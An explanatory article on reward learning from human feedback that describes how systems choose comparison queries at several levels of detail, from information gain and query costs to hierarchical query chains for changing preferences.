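# Hierarchical and multi-level queries for learning rewards from human feedback

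## What does it mean to ask people for feedback at several levels?

In reward learning, a machine learning system uses human feedback to infer a function, called the reward model, that scores behaviour by how well it matches what people want. Engineers then use the reward model to train an agent, such as a robot controller or a text generator, by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, the reward model scores the results, and training shifts the agent towards whatever scores well. This approach suits tasks in which people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it.

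Multi-level query designs, a small family of methods in this field, collect feedback at two or more levels of detail, such as a judgment of a whole car journey and another of one lane change, or a choice and the reason for it. Many of them also choose each question by how informative its answer is likely to be, because human attention is usually limited.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A company could ask a passenger to demonstrate how they want a self-driving car to drive. But *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) points out that people find some behaviour, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, hard to demonstrate, and that they also struggle to say how much numerical reward a manoeuvre deserves. Demonstrations can also mislead. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) cites the group's earlier finding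 that people think they want a car that drives as they do but actually want a more defensive one.

So the system instead shows two short clips and asks which one the passenger prefers. In clip A, a white car cuts in ahead and the passenger's car brakes to make room. In clip B, the passenger's car speeds up and closes the gap. A question put to a person is a query, and a query of this kind is a comparison. Each clip is a segment, which is a short piece of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions). A complete trajectory is an episode.

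To learn from the answer, the system needs an assumption about how answers depend on reward. The usual one is the logistic choice model, also known as the Bradley-Terry model after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward of clip A in the passenger's eyes. Then

P(passenger picks A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The probability of picking A depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%. If A's reward is higher by 3, it is about 95%. Nothing else sets the reward scale, so a difference of 1 means only that people pick the better option about 73% of the time.

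Researchers adjust the formula to fit real people. Basu and colleagues multiply the rewards by a rationality coefficient. Doubling the coefficient raises the 73% to 88%, and setting it to zero makes every answer random. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Under that assumption, the 73% falls to about 71%, and the probability never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in reward.

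A system can also use the formula in reverse, to infer what a passenger prefers from their answers. Suppose it allows for only two kinds of passenger, a patient one for whom A is better by 1 and a hurried one for whom B is better by 1, and initially gives them equal probability. If the passenger picks A, the probability that they are patient rises to 73%. Two more such answers on similar pairs raise it to 95%. Practical systems do the same with far more candidates. Sadigh and colleagues keep a probability distribution over a continuous space of possible rewards, while Christiano and colleagues train neural networks to predict people's past comparisons.

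### Scarce answers, and two ways of spending them

An answer with two options carries at most one bit of information, and a noisy one carries less. A deep reinforcement learning agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for any person to watch and grade. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people about less than 1% of the agent's interactions and used the reward model to score the rest. Their clips lasted one or two seconds, and hired raters took three to five seconds per query on average. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On Atari games, the researchers used 5,500 comparisons and got more mixed results.

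They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour, against about $25 for computing, and concluded that further savings in labels already had diminishing returns. That is a fair objection to trying to save labels when people are judging two-second clips that anyone can judge, but a person needs hours to read a novel. Judging a computer program takes an expert, and Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, say that systems for such tasks must concentrate on highly informative feedback.

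A system that can collect only a limited number of answers can choose its queries in two broad ways. In passive labelling, it collects feedback on examples drawn at random or in the order they arrive. In active querying, it picks each query for how informative the answer is likely to be, using a criterion such as the expected fall in its uncertainty about the reward. With the two imaginary passengers, a random draw might produce a pair of clips in which one car drives off the road. Patient and hurried passengers would both choose the other clip, so the answer would leave the odds between them at fifty-fifty. They would answer the merging pair differently, so that answer would help the system tell which passenger it has.

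What counts as informative depends on the purpose. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is based on the observation that a learner rarely needs an accurate reward everywhere, only enough to find good behaviour. In the paper's opening illustration, finding good behaviour takes two queries instead of four. Requests for demonstrations can also be chosen to be informative. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that chooses the conditions under which an expert gives a demonstration. In small simulated environments, it needed substantially fewer demonstrations than passive selection.

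Active querying can also do worse than choosing pairs at random. This happened in some tasks when Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors and sent people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. They called their disagreement measure a crude approximation, so the poor results may be due more to that measure than to active querying itself.

This distinction is easy to confuse with two others. The first is timing, since a system can draw queries at random and still keep drawing them throughout training. Timing matters a good deal. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever trying to score, and played endless volleys. The second is who initiates the feedback. Metz and colleagues separate reactive feedback, which a person gives on request, from proactive feedback, which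 a person volunteers. An answer to a query is reactive even if the query was drawn at random.

### Four senses of "level"

A level is the degree of detail at which a person judges. Researchers use the word, and related terms such as "granularity" and "hierarchy", to mean at least four different things. The driving example can illustrate all of them.

| Sense of level | Coarser question | Finer question |
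|---|---|---|
| Span of time | Which of these two journeys did you prefer? | Which of these two-second merges did you prefer? |
| Task structure | Was this exit the right one to aim for? | Given that exit, was this lane change a good step towards it? |
| Depth of explanation | Which merge do you prefer? | Which feature, such as speed or distance to the other car, mattered most in your choice? |
| Grouping | How would you rank these piles of similar driving scenes? | Which of these two scenes is better? |

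People can be asked to judge a single step, a segment or a whole episode. A survey, *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), observes that when a simulated body is very unlike a human one, people can hardly tell whether one action in one state is good, and that they find it more natural to give a preference between stretches of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons of single frames than of clips to reach the same result. Longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. Raters needed a while to understand even a very short clip, and judging time grew in proportion to clip length only beyond a certain length, so the researchers used the shortest clips for which it did. Even those may have been too short for the game Qbert, where the agent trained on human feedback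 never got past the first level. Whole episodes take more human time per comparison. Compared with earlier work that used them, the 2017 experiments collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time, though the tasks differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Each of these experiments used one clip length at a time, so they can help in choosing a level but don't show whether mixing levels helps.

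Levels of task structure differ from spans of time, though the two can look alike. Someone can divide a journey into segments using only a clock, but dividing it into a goal and steps requires knowing what the behaviour is for. For example, a driver can choose an exit in a moment, and that choice governs the next ten minutes of driving. Judging a step also depends on which goal has been chosen, since a lane change that makes sense on the way to one exit may be pointless on the way to another.

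When the levels differ in depth of explanation, the person sees the same behaviour at each level. Basu and colleagues show people two driving clips, ask which one they prefer, and then ask which feature was most responsible for that preference. In their experiments, the reward is a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. The second answer is therefore about the features that make up the reward, whereas a shorter clip would only have shown a smaller piece of behaviour.

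Grouping lets a person judge many behaviours at once. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* (2022), people sort similar states of a simulated robot into clusters and rank the clusters. Unlike the states in a segment, those in a cluster need not be consecutive. The researchers first asked people to give an average reward for each cluster, but people found this difficult. Ranking also worked better than comparing clusters in pairs. Participants looked at still images, so the method as tested suits only tasks that can be judged from a single frame.

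Two queries can differ in several of these respects at once. For example, people who judge a whole episode are often also judging whether the agent reached its goal. It is still useful to distinguish these respects, because a result about one does not carry over to the others. Evidence that people compare clips faster than episodes, for instance, does not show whether they can name their reasons.

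### The narrow meaning of "hierarchical query"

Basu, Bıyık and colleagues use "hierarchical query" as a technical term with a more specific meaning. *Active Learning of Reward Dynamics from Hierarchical Queries* (2019) defines it as a sequence of comparisons in which each one continues from the option the person chose before. The passenger watches an opening scene, chooses between two ways it might go on, and then chooses between two continuations of that choice. The aim is to catch changes of mood, such as a calm driver losing patience after someone cuts in. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses the term for the same idea. Every comparison in the sequence collects the same kind of judgement, a preference between two stretches of driving, and "hierarchical" describes how each question follows from the previous answer. "Multi-level query design" is the wider term for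 any scheme that collects feedback at two or more levels.

### Hierarchy in the agent and hierarchy in the questions

Engineers also use "hierarchy" to describe the structure of an agent. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one part of the agent sets intermediate goals and another part works out the movements that reach them. This structure does not determine what people have to judge. A robot with a planner and a separate motor controller could learn from comparisons of whole episodes alone. Conversely, the driving experiments with feature questions asked people questions at two levels, while the car optimised one weighted sum.

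*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, argues that the reasons for building agents in layers also apply to reward models, and that layered reward models would let users give both low-level and high-level feedback. If each layer of the reward model covers the same stretch of time as a layer of the agent, it can be used to train that layer. This is meant to help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many earlier actions led to a late result, which is hard when the only feedback is a signal at the end that the whole task failed.

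Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Low-level feedback would cover spelling, fluency and tone, while high-level feedback would cover plot and character development, which nobody can judge from one paragraph. The example fits two of the senses above, since spelling and plot differ both in how much text a reader must see and in which aspect of it they are judging.

In the agenda, Leike and colleagues also use the novel to illustrate recursive reward modelling, in which assistant agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace the characters so that the user can evaluate the book without reading all of it. This method adds layers of agents that help with the judging, whereas hierarchical feedback splits up the judgement itself. A user could have such assistants and still give a single overall verdict.

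Leike and colleagues list hierarchical feedback as one possible way to reduce the amount of feedback needed. They report no experiment on it and say that all their approaches need more research. The proposal also requires the agent's layers to match the units readers think in, such as scenes and chapters. This may be hard to achieve, because the layers could settle into stretches of behaviour that mean nothing to a reader.

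### Where the four senses sit among types of feedback

Metz and colleagues conducted the most systematic survey of the field so far, covering 141 papers and classifying human feedback along nine dimensions. One dimension is whether the person evaluates or instructs, and another is whether a judgement is absolute ("this was good") or relative ("this was better than that").

Temporal granularity is a separate dimension that describes the span of time the feedback covers. Its four values are state, segment, episode and entire behaviour. Feedback on entire behaviour applies beyond any one episode, as when an owner tells the robot never to fold shirts because they go on hangers.

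Depth of explanation falls mostly under a dimension that Metz and colleagues call content level, which separates feedback on a particular instance of behaviour from feedback on a feature. For example, someone choosing between two clips is judging instances, and names a feature when they explain the choice. Metz and colleagues suggest that feature feedback might generalise more broadly and so change the reward model more than advice about one step would. A third level, the meta level, covers remarks about the person giving the feedback, such as an owner's warning that their poor eyesight makes small objects hard to tell apart.

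None of the framework's nine dimensions is devoted to task structure, so they do not directly record whether a person is judging a goal or a step towards it. The framework classifies naming subgoals both as feature-level content and as descriptive feedback, which supplies background information without grading or instructing.

Every piece of feedback has a target, the behaviour it applies to, which may be a single state-action pair, an episode or a set of episodes. In practice, feedback on groups and feedback on features can overlap. To implement descriptive feedback, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) used a program to sort state-action pairs into as many as 10,000 clusters and assign each cluster one averaged value. Because the program computed those values, the experiment shows how a learner could use such feedback but not how well people could provide it.

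In the framework's terms, a multi-level query design collects feedback at more than one temporal granularity, content level or target size. Metz and colleagues expect that a system that can adapt the granularity of its queries will get better-targeted and more varied feedback. They base this on a classification of other people's work rather than on a trial. Such a system would also have to choose both what to show and how closely the person should look for each query, which is harder than only choosing clips to compare.

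## How does a learner choose which question to ask, and at which level?

An active learner keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the rewards the person might have. It scores a pool of candidate queries against that belief, asks the one with the highest score, updates the belief with the answer, and repeats. If the pool contains questions at several levels, the learner can use the same score to choose the level too, as long as scores are comparable across levels, such as between a question about a two-second merge and one about a whole journey.

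### One turn of the loop

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) sets out a version of this loop that several later methods build on. It assumes that the reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of known features. In the paper's driving simulator, the features are the car's distance from the lane centre, speed, heading and smallest distance to other cars. The learner must find the weights, ω.

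A belief over four weights rarely has a convenient formula, so the system represents it by a sample of possible weight vectors in which the more probable ones turn up more often. For each vector, the logistic choice model gives the probability of each answer to each query. When the person gives answer q to query Q, Bayes' rule updates the belief b:

b_new(ω) ∝ P(q | Q, ω) · b(ω).

This is the calculation that raised the patient passenger from 50% to 73% in the earlier example with two candidates.

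For their main comparison of scoring methods, the researchers generated a pool of 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance and searched all of it to choose each question. A system can also construct each pair by optimising the two trajectories directly, but this is slow.

The loop also works with reward models other than a weighted sum. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process, a flexible model that assigns probabilities to whole functions. In one experiment, a robot played a kind of mini-golf with eight targets of different value. The Gaussian process needed only the speed and angle of the shot, while a weighted sum would have needed several features, such as the distance to each target.

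### Volume removal and the question that teaches nothing

Sadigh and colleagues (2017) scored queries by volume removal, which favours the query whose answer is expected to remove the most probability. In the earlier example, the patient and hurried passengers each have a probability of 0.5. When shown the merging clips, the patient one picks clip A 73% of the time and the hurried one 27%. If the answer is A, Bayes' rule multiplies their probabilities by 0.73 and 0.27, giving 0.365 and 0.135, which add up to 0.5. The system then rescales these to add up to 1, but the volume removed is the 0.5 lost before rescaling.

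Write p(q) for the probability of answer q, averaged over the belief. Then

expected volume removed = Σ p(q) · (1 − p(q)) = 1 − Σ p(q)²,

where the sums run over the possible answers. With two options, the maximum is 0.5, which a query reaches when the system expects both answers equally. This seems sensible, since a good player of twenty questions also tries to halve the possibilities. But the formula contains only the average p(q), so it cannot separate a question on which the two passengers disagree from one on which each of them would toss a coin.

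The extreme case is to show clip A twice and ask which showing the passenger prefers. Either passenger picks the first showing half of the time, so any answer multiplies both probabilities by 0.5. The volume removed is 0.5, the highest possible, but after rescaling the belief is unchanged. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, in general, a query made of K copies of one trajectory scores 1 − 1/K, the maximum for any query with K options.

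The table compares four queries for the two passengers. Information gain, in the last column, is the alternative score that Bıyık and colleagues propose.

| Pair of clips | Patient passenger picks the first | Hurried passenger picks the first | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same clip twice | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A merge where the rewards differ by 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
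| A merge where the rewards differ by 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.72 bits |
| A safe drive, then one that leaves the road | 95% | 95% | 0.09 | 0 bits |

Volume removal correctly gives a low score to the pair in which one car leaves the road, but it cannot rank the other three. A designer could ban exact duplicates, but near duplicates would remain. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that has learned only that its passenger likes to merge at some speed between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would split this range in half, but nobody can feel the difference. Asking about 22 or 28 would split the range at the same point, and most people could answer it.

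### Information gain

Information gain measures what an answer does to the belief after rescaling. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty: H = −Σ p · log₂ p. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, an event with a 90% probability has about 0.47 bits, and a certainty has none. The information gain of a query is the entropy of the belief now, minus the entropy expected once the answer is in:

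I(ω; q | Q) = H(ω) − E[H(ω | q)].

The same quantity can be written in terms of the answers alone:

I(ω; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | Q, ω)].

Here H(q | Q) is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The term after the minus sign is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's reward were known, averaged over the system's belief about that reward. This term is large when people would find the options hard to tell apart. A good query therefore has an answer that the system cannot predict but the person can give with confidence.

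When the same clip is shown twice, the system's uncertainty and the person's uncertainty are both 1 bit, so the information gain is zero. That makes it the worst query under information gain, although it is among the best under volume removal. For the merge with a difference of 1, the system's uncertainty is 1 bit and the person's is 0.84, which leaves a gain of 0.16. When the difference is 3, the person's uncertainty falls to 0.28 bits, and the gain rises more than fourfold. Information gain therefore favors easy questions by definition, without a separate rule. Computing it takes about as much work as computing volume removal.

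Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly generated rewards for each. Learning was faster with information gain on all four. They then tested both scores with people. Fifteen participants answered questions about the driving simulator and a simulated robot that tosses an object into baskets, and twelve answered questions about a physical robot arm. Each saw 15 queries from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. Participants rated the information-gain queries as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also reported less often that they could not tell the options apart in information-gain queries, and at the end they preferred the behaviour learned through information gain.

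Adding an "about equal" button partly fixes volume removal. The researchers' model of such answers predicts that a person shown two identical clips will press the button 46% of the time and pick each clip 27% of the time. Because the answers are no longer equally likely, this trivial query no longer gets the top score. Volume removal improved greatly with the button but still learned more slowly than information gain.

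All this depends on the choice model. A query is "easy" only in the sense that the model predicts a confident answer, so the score will be inaccurate if the model is wrong about human error. Easy questions can also make people underestimate what the robot has learned, as happened in later research cited by Bıyık and colleagues.

### Bits per query or bits per second

Information gain puts questions at different levels on the same scale, but it ignores how long they take to answer. In a hypothetical example, a system has narrowed a passenger's reward to two equally likely groups, and it can separate them by asking either of two questions. Comparing clips takes the passenger 10 seconds, and they answer wrongly 10% of the time. Comparing whole episodes takes 30 seconds, but they answer wrongly only 2% of the time because they have seen more.

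In both cases, the system's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. A 10% error rate reduces the information gained from the clip question by 0.469 bits, to 0.531 bits. A 2% error rate reduces the gain from the episode question by 0.141 bits, to 0.859 bits. The system therefore chooses the episode question if it maximizes information per query. If it maximizes information per second, it chooses the clip question, which yields 0.053 bits per second compared with 0.029 for the episode question.

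| Way of counting | Clip | Episode | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per query | 0.531 | 0.859 | Episode |
| Bits per second of answering | 0.053 | 0.029 | Clip |
| Bits per second, with a 45-second wait before each query | 0.010 | 0.011 | Episode |
| Bits minus 0.01 for each second | 0.431 | 0.559 | Episode |
| Bits minus 0.02 for each second | 0.331 | 0.259 | Clip |

The 45-second wait comes from one of Bıyık and colleagues' user studies, where the robot took about that long to compute each query and several participants complained. A fixed wait adds proportionally more time to short questions. In the example, the two levels come out equal when the wait is about 22 seconds.

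Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, shorten the wait between queries by choosing several at once. The queries in a batch must differ from one another, or the system will collect the same information several times. The system also needs more queries overall, because it chooses the queries in a batch without seeing each other's answers. Multi-level designs have a further drawback, because a batch cannot include a follow-up that depends on one of its own answers.

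The clip's advantage also shrinks if the system keeps asking about the same thing. One clip answer gives 0.531 bits, but three about the same two groups give only 0.862 bits in total because they partly repeat one another. They take 30 seconds, and one episode question gives almost exactly as much information in that time. Three clips about three separate unknowns would give 1.59 bits. So a system should favour short questions while it has many different things to find out, and this preference should weaken as fewer unknowns remain.

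Bıyık and colleagues subtract the cost of a query from its information gain instead of dividing by it. This requires an exchange rate between bits and effort, and the choice of rate can determine the level of the question, as the last two rows of the table show. Subtraction also provides a stopping rule. They prove that, under their assumptions, the system should stop asking exactly when every available query costs more than it gains. At 0.06 bits per second, neither question in the example would be worth asking. Their simulations based cost on difficulty rather than time, assigning higher costs to queries whose options differed in several features at once, on the idea that these are harder to interpret. The rule stopped close to the best point on all four tasks.

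No experiment in this section lets a learner choose between clips and episodes in this way. The error rates and times above are assumptions, though the trade-off resembles the one Christiano and colleagues found between short and long clips.

### Choosing among kinds of feedback

Researchers have tested ways to choose among kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations, corrections and comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues simply fixed the order in advance. Their system first collects demonstrations, which give it a rough idea of the whole reward, and then asks for comparisons to settle the details. In simulation, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. But on the simulated robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the system learned more slowly when it started with three demonstrations than when it started with one.

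A fixed order suits feedback that the system doesn't request, such as demonstrations given before training. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that when a system can request several kinds of feedback, the best order may depend on how informative each kind is and how much effort it takes to give. Callaghan's (2023) master's thesis, *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, presents INQUIRE, a system that chooses which kind to request at every turn. It can request a demonstration, a correction to a trajectory that it shows, a comparison of two trajectories, or a yes-or-no verdict on one.

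To compare these, INQUIRE treats every answer as a choice that accepts some trajectories and rejects others. A person who gives a demonstration accepts one trajectory and rejects all the others they could have shown. In a correction, they accept the new version and reject the original. A "yes" accepts the trajectory on show over all the rest, and a "no" does the reverse. The probability of an answer c then has the same basic form for every kind:

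P(c | ω) = Σ exp(β · R(t)) over the accepted trajectories, divided by the same sum over the accepted and rejected ones together.

Here β is the rationality coefficient. At each turn, INQUIRE samples random trajectories from the robot's current state and finds the most informative question of each of the four kinds. It divides each question's information gain by the logarithm of that kind's cost and asks the question with the highest ratio. It then refits its sample of weights to all the answers so far.

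Callaghan set illustrative costs of 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a verdict. Taking the logarithm shrinks these differences. A demonstration has four times the cost of a verdict, but its score is divided by a number only 1.9 times as large. Dividing by the logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit of cost, which dividing by the cost itself does not. In the invented example, this rule would pick the episode if times were measured in seconds, but the clip if they were measured in units of five seconds.

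INQUIRE's choices changed as it learned. Without query costs, it usually requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In a task of estimating eight numbers directly, where demonstrations were unavailable, it requested corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries and comparisons after that. With query costs, it requested more verdicts, which had a low cost.

Over four simulated tasks, INQUIRE learned better on average than systems restricted to one kind of feedback, and better than Bıyık and colleagues' approach of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. Its lead was clearest when the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same starting state, where repeated demonstrations add little because they are nearly identical. But Bıyık and colleagues' approach chose its comparisons by volume removal, so part of INQUIRE's lead over it may come from using a better score to choose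 questions rather than from being free to choose the kind of feedback. The simulated teacher also always gave the best possible answer, and INQUIRE used the same β for every kind of feedback. The experiments therefore leave out differences in error rates, which were half of the trade-off in the example with clips and episodes.

In a later chapter, Callaghan let a learner choose among the same four kinds of question by information gain alone. On a simulated task of arranging pizza toppings with six features, asking only for demonstrations did at least as well as active selection in eight of nine pairings of learner and teacher. In that chapter's user study, eleven people taught learners that all chose their questions actively, so the study compares ways of modelling the reward but does not show whether active selection helped.

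The same chapter shows that the choice of question can depend heavily on computational shortcuts. In a simulated moon landing, the learner almost always requested demonstrations when it generated trajectories as it went, but it asked for more varied feedback when it drew them from a stored set of 2,200. Callaghan suspects that the learner favored demonstrations because the number of possible trajectories was vast. This is plausible, because a demonstration treated as a choice among N trajectories can carry up to log₂ N bits, while a comparison of two carries at most one.

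*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) describes a system that first decides where to ask and then in what format. The robot already knows its main task and has to learn which actions cause side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. The formats include approving an action, correcting it, ranking two actions and demonstrating a safe one. Two of the formats also have an annotated version, in which the person adds whether the harm was mild or severe. Choosing between the plain and annotated versions sets the depth of the feedback, which is the closest that either system comes to choosing a level.

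To decide where to ask, the system groups similar states into clusters. It samples at least one state from each cluster and more from those where recent feedback has contradicted its predictions most. It then picks one format for the whole batch of states, using a score that takes account of

- the information that the format has provided so far,
- the cost of an answer in that format,
- the probability that the person will answer at all, and
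- a bonus for formats that it has rarely tried.

INQUIRE calculates in advance how much information each possible question would provide, whereas Anand and Saisubramanian's system tries different formats and learns from experience which are most informative. Their printed formula divides by the information a format has provided so far, which would favour the least informative formats and initially mean dividing by zero. This is probably a misprint, because they write that the system maximises this information.

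In four simulated environments, the system caused about as little harm as the best alternative, or less. The alternatives included always using the lowest-cost format, always using the format most likely to get an answer, and choosing states at random. In a navigation task, avoiding harm raised the average cost of reaching the goal to 49, compared with 36 for a robot that ignored side effects and 51 for one that knew the true penalties.

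The experiments also showed that no fixed order of formats is best for every task. The robot did better with demonstrations before corrections when pushing a box, but with corrections first in the vase task. This is the strongest evidence in the paper for adaptive choice. However, the clustering was easy in the navigation and vase tasks, because the relevant features allow only three combinations and the researchers used three clusters. The method also assumes that people answer accurately, and that their habits and the effort feedback takes them are known in advance. Anand and Saisubramanian have not yet tested it with users.

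### Ignoring differences that do not change behaviour

In the pizza task, the learner chose the questions it expected to teach it most about the reward, but the test measured how close its behaviour came to the teacher's ideal. Many different weights can lead to the same behaviour, so a question that only distinguishes between them has information gain but doesn't improve the behaviour. This may help to explain why active selection did no better in this task than demonstrations alone.

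Earlier methods addressed this problem by focusing on the best behaviour. Wilde and colleagues (2020), for example, look for two plausible reward functions for which mistaking one for the other would hurt performance most, and show the person the best trajectory under each. But the system must then be able to find the best trajectory for any reward function, which is often hard.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer say which differences matter. The designer supplies an alignment measure f(ω, ω′), which is high when two rewards agree in the respect that counts. The system then asks the query after which two rewards drawn at random from its belief should agree most:

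score(Q) = Σ p(q) · E[f(ω, ω′) | q].

The sum again runs over the possible answers, and the expectation is over pairs drawn from the belief updated with q. Calculating this directly would require a new sample for each possible answer to each query. Ellis and colleagues rearrange the formula so that one sample from the current belief is enough for every query in the pool. They also show that ordinary information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the probability that the updated belief assigns to a reward.

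Suppose a system does not know whether a passenger is patient or hurried, or whether they mind gravel roads, and the car will only ever drive in a city without gravel. It can ask about merging, where 10% of answers are wrong, or about gravel, where 2% are wrong. The gravel question has the higher information gain, 0.859 bits compared with 0.531. Now let f be 1 if two rewards agree about merging and 0 otherwise. After the gravel question, two rewards drawn at random from the system's belief still agree half the time, so the score is 0.5. After the merging question, the belief about merging is 90 to 10, so two draws agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the merging question scores higher.

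The researchers tested three measures. The first checks whether two rewards predict the same answers to comparisons, and the second whether they rank a set of trajectories in the same way. The third, EPIC, is an existing distance between reward functions that ignores certain differences that don't affect the best behaviour. In each experiment, the system asked questions about one setting and had to use the learned reward in another. In one, it learned a reward for feeding a patient with one model of robot arm, then had to apply it to a different model. In another, it learned what makes good writing from comments on a Reddit forum about pets, then had to judge comments on a philosophy forum.

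The new scores beat information gain in all three experiments, by as much as 85% according to Ellis and colleagues. Simulated people gave all the answers. In the Reddit experiment, "good writing" meant a random weighting of automatic measures such as readability and sentiment, so the result is about how to choose questions, not about people's taste in prose. Also on Reddit, the score based on predicted answers did better than the score based on rankings, even when the test was about rankings, so the measure a designer cares about is not always the best one for selecting questions.

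This approach is appealing for multi-level queries because questions that take little effort to answer could replace those that take more. A system might ask about short texts, choosing the questions that would most reduce its uncertainty about how to judge long ones. Ellis and colleagues mention this use, but the forums in their experiment differed in topic, and the experiment was not designed to vary length.

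### Why choosing one question at a time can go wrong

All of these methods are greedy, meaning they choose the best next question without planning the ones after it. The reason, according to Bıyık and colleagues, is that finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Even planning two questions ahead would mean considering every follow-up to each of the two answers to each question, or about 500 billion combinations for a pool of 500,000 comparisons.

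Greedy selection is least reliable when a coarse question has little value of its own but makes a finer one informative. In another invented case, a car can ask its passenger where they are going. The answer provides 0 bits about the reward because it is not evidence of how they like to be driven. But until the system knows the destination, it cannot interpret the passenger's verdict on a single lane change, so that verdict also provides 0 bits. Once it knows the destination, each verdict provides 0.859 bits about some new aspect of driving style. The car can also ask the passenger to compare unrelated clips, which provides 0.531 bits per comparison.

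A greedy learner picks the clips every time and has 5.3 bits after ten questions. A learner that asks about the destination first is behind for the first two questions, but it is ahead from the third and reaches 7.7 bits after ten. Dividing information gain by cost would not help the greedy learner, because the destination question's immediate gain is zero whatever its cost. If the car had no clips to show, the stopping rule would end the session before the learner had learned anything. The proof behind that rule assumes that each answer depends only on the question and the person's reward, but here the answers also depend on the destination.

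Greedy selection has a guarantee when questions have diminishing returns, meaning that no answer can make a later question more valuable. Under the precise version of this condition, called adaptive submodularity, Ellis and colleagues' method achieves on average at least 63% of the improvement that the best possible plan could. They note that the scores in common use do not meet the condition. Information gain has no guarantee. Volume removal has one, but it covers the volume removed before rescaling, and a query comparing two identical clips removes as much of that volume as any other query.

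The greedy step also weakens Bıyık and colleagues' proof that a system should collect demonstrations before it asks for comparisons. The proof assumes that a learner learns at least as much from a sequence of questions chosen after the demonstrations as from one chosen before them. That is certain for a single question, but a greedy learner could choose well at first and still end up with the worse sequence. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

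A designer who knows which questions depend on which can avoid the problem without a general search. The designer can put the coarse question and its follow-up in the pool as a single query, so that the system compares their combined value with the combined effort of answering them.

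## What can a chain of linked comparisons reveal that single comparisons cannot?

The hierarchical query method of Basu and colleagues (2019) allows a person's reward to change during a drive, whereas the methods described so far assume that each person has one fixed reward. Each item in the query pool is a chain made of a context clip, which the person only watches, and two comparisons that continue from it, a question and its follow-up. The system scores the whole chain before asking any part of it.

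### Why a change of mood looks like noise

Suppose a white car is merging ahead, and a passenger can choose between braking (option A) and closing the gap (option B). When calm, the passenger picks A 90% of the time. When rushed, the same passenger picks A only 20% of the time. Their mood depends on what has just happened. After a clip in which another car cuts them off, the chance that they are rushed is 80%. After a clip of light traffic, it is 30%. They then choose A with these probabilities:

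after the cut-off: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 34%

after light traffic: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%.

A system that learns from isolated comparisons has no record of what happened before each one. If half of its questions follow each kind of event, the passenger chooses A 51.5% of the time. A logistic choice model with one reward fits this with a reward difference of just 0.06, which implies that the passenger is nearly indifferent. In fact, A's reward is higher by 2.2 when the passenger is calm and lower by 1.4 when they are rushed.

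More single comparisons may not solve the problem. Basu and colleagues cite a theoretical result that comparisons of two options can identify only a single fixed reward. For example, a passenger might spend half the time in a mood to go fast and the other half in a mood to go slowly, with equally strong preferences in each. For any pair of clips, the probabilities of picking the first clip in the two moods add up to 100%, so the average is always 50%. Someone with no preferences would give the same answers, so no number of single comparisons could tell these two people apart. A context clip can help because it shifts the balance between the moods, which moves the answers away from 50%.

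### A reward for each mood

In Basu and colleagues' model, each mood m has its own weights, w_m. The reward of a trajectory ξ in that mood is w_m · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) is the list of the trajectory's features. The driving experiments use five features: speed, distance to other cars, distance to the road's edges, position in the lane and alignment with the road. In a given mood, the person chooses between two clips according to the logistic choice model.

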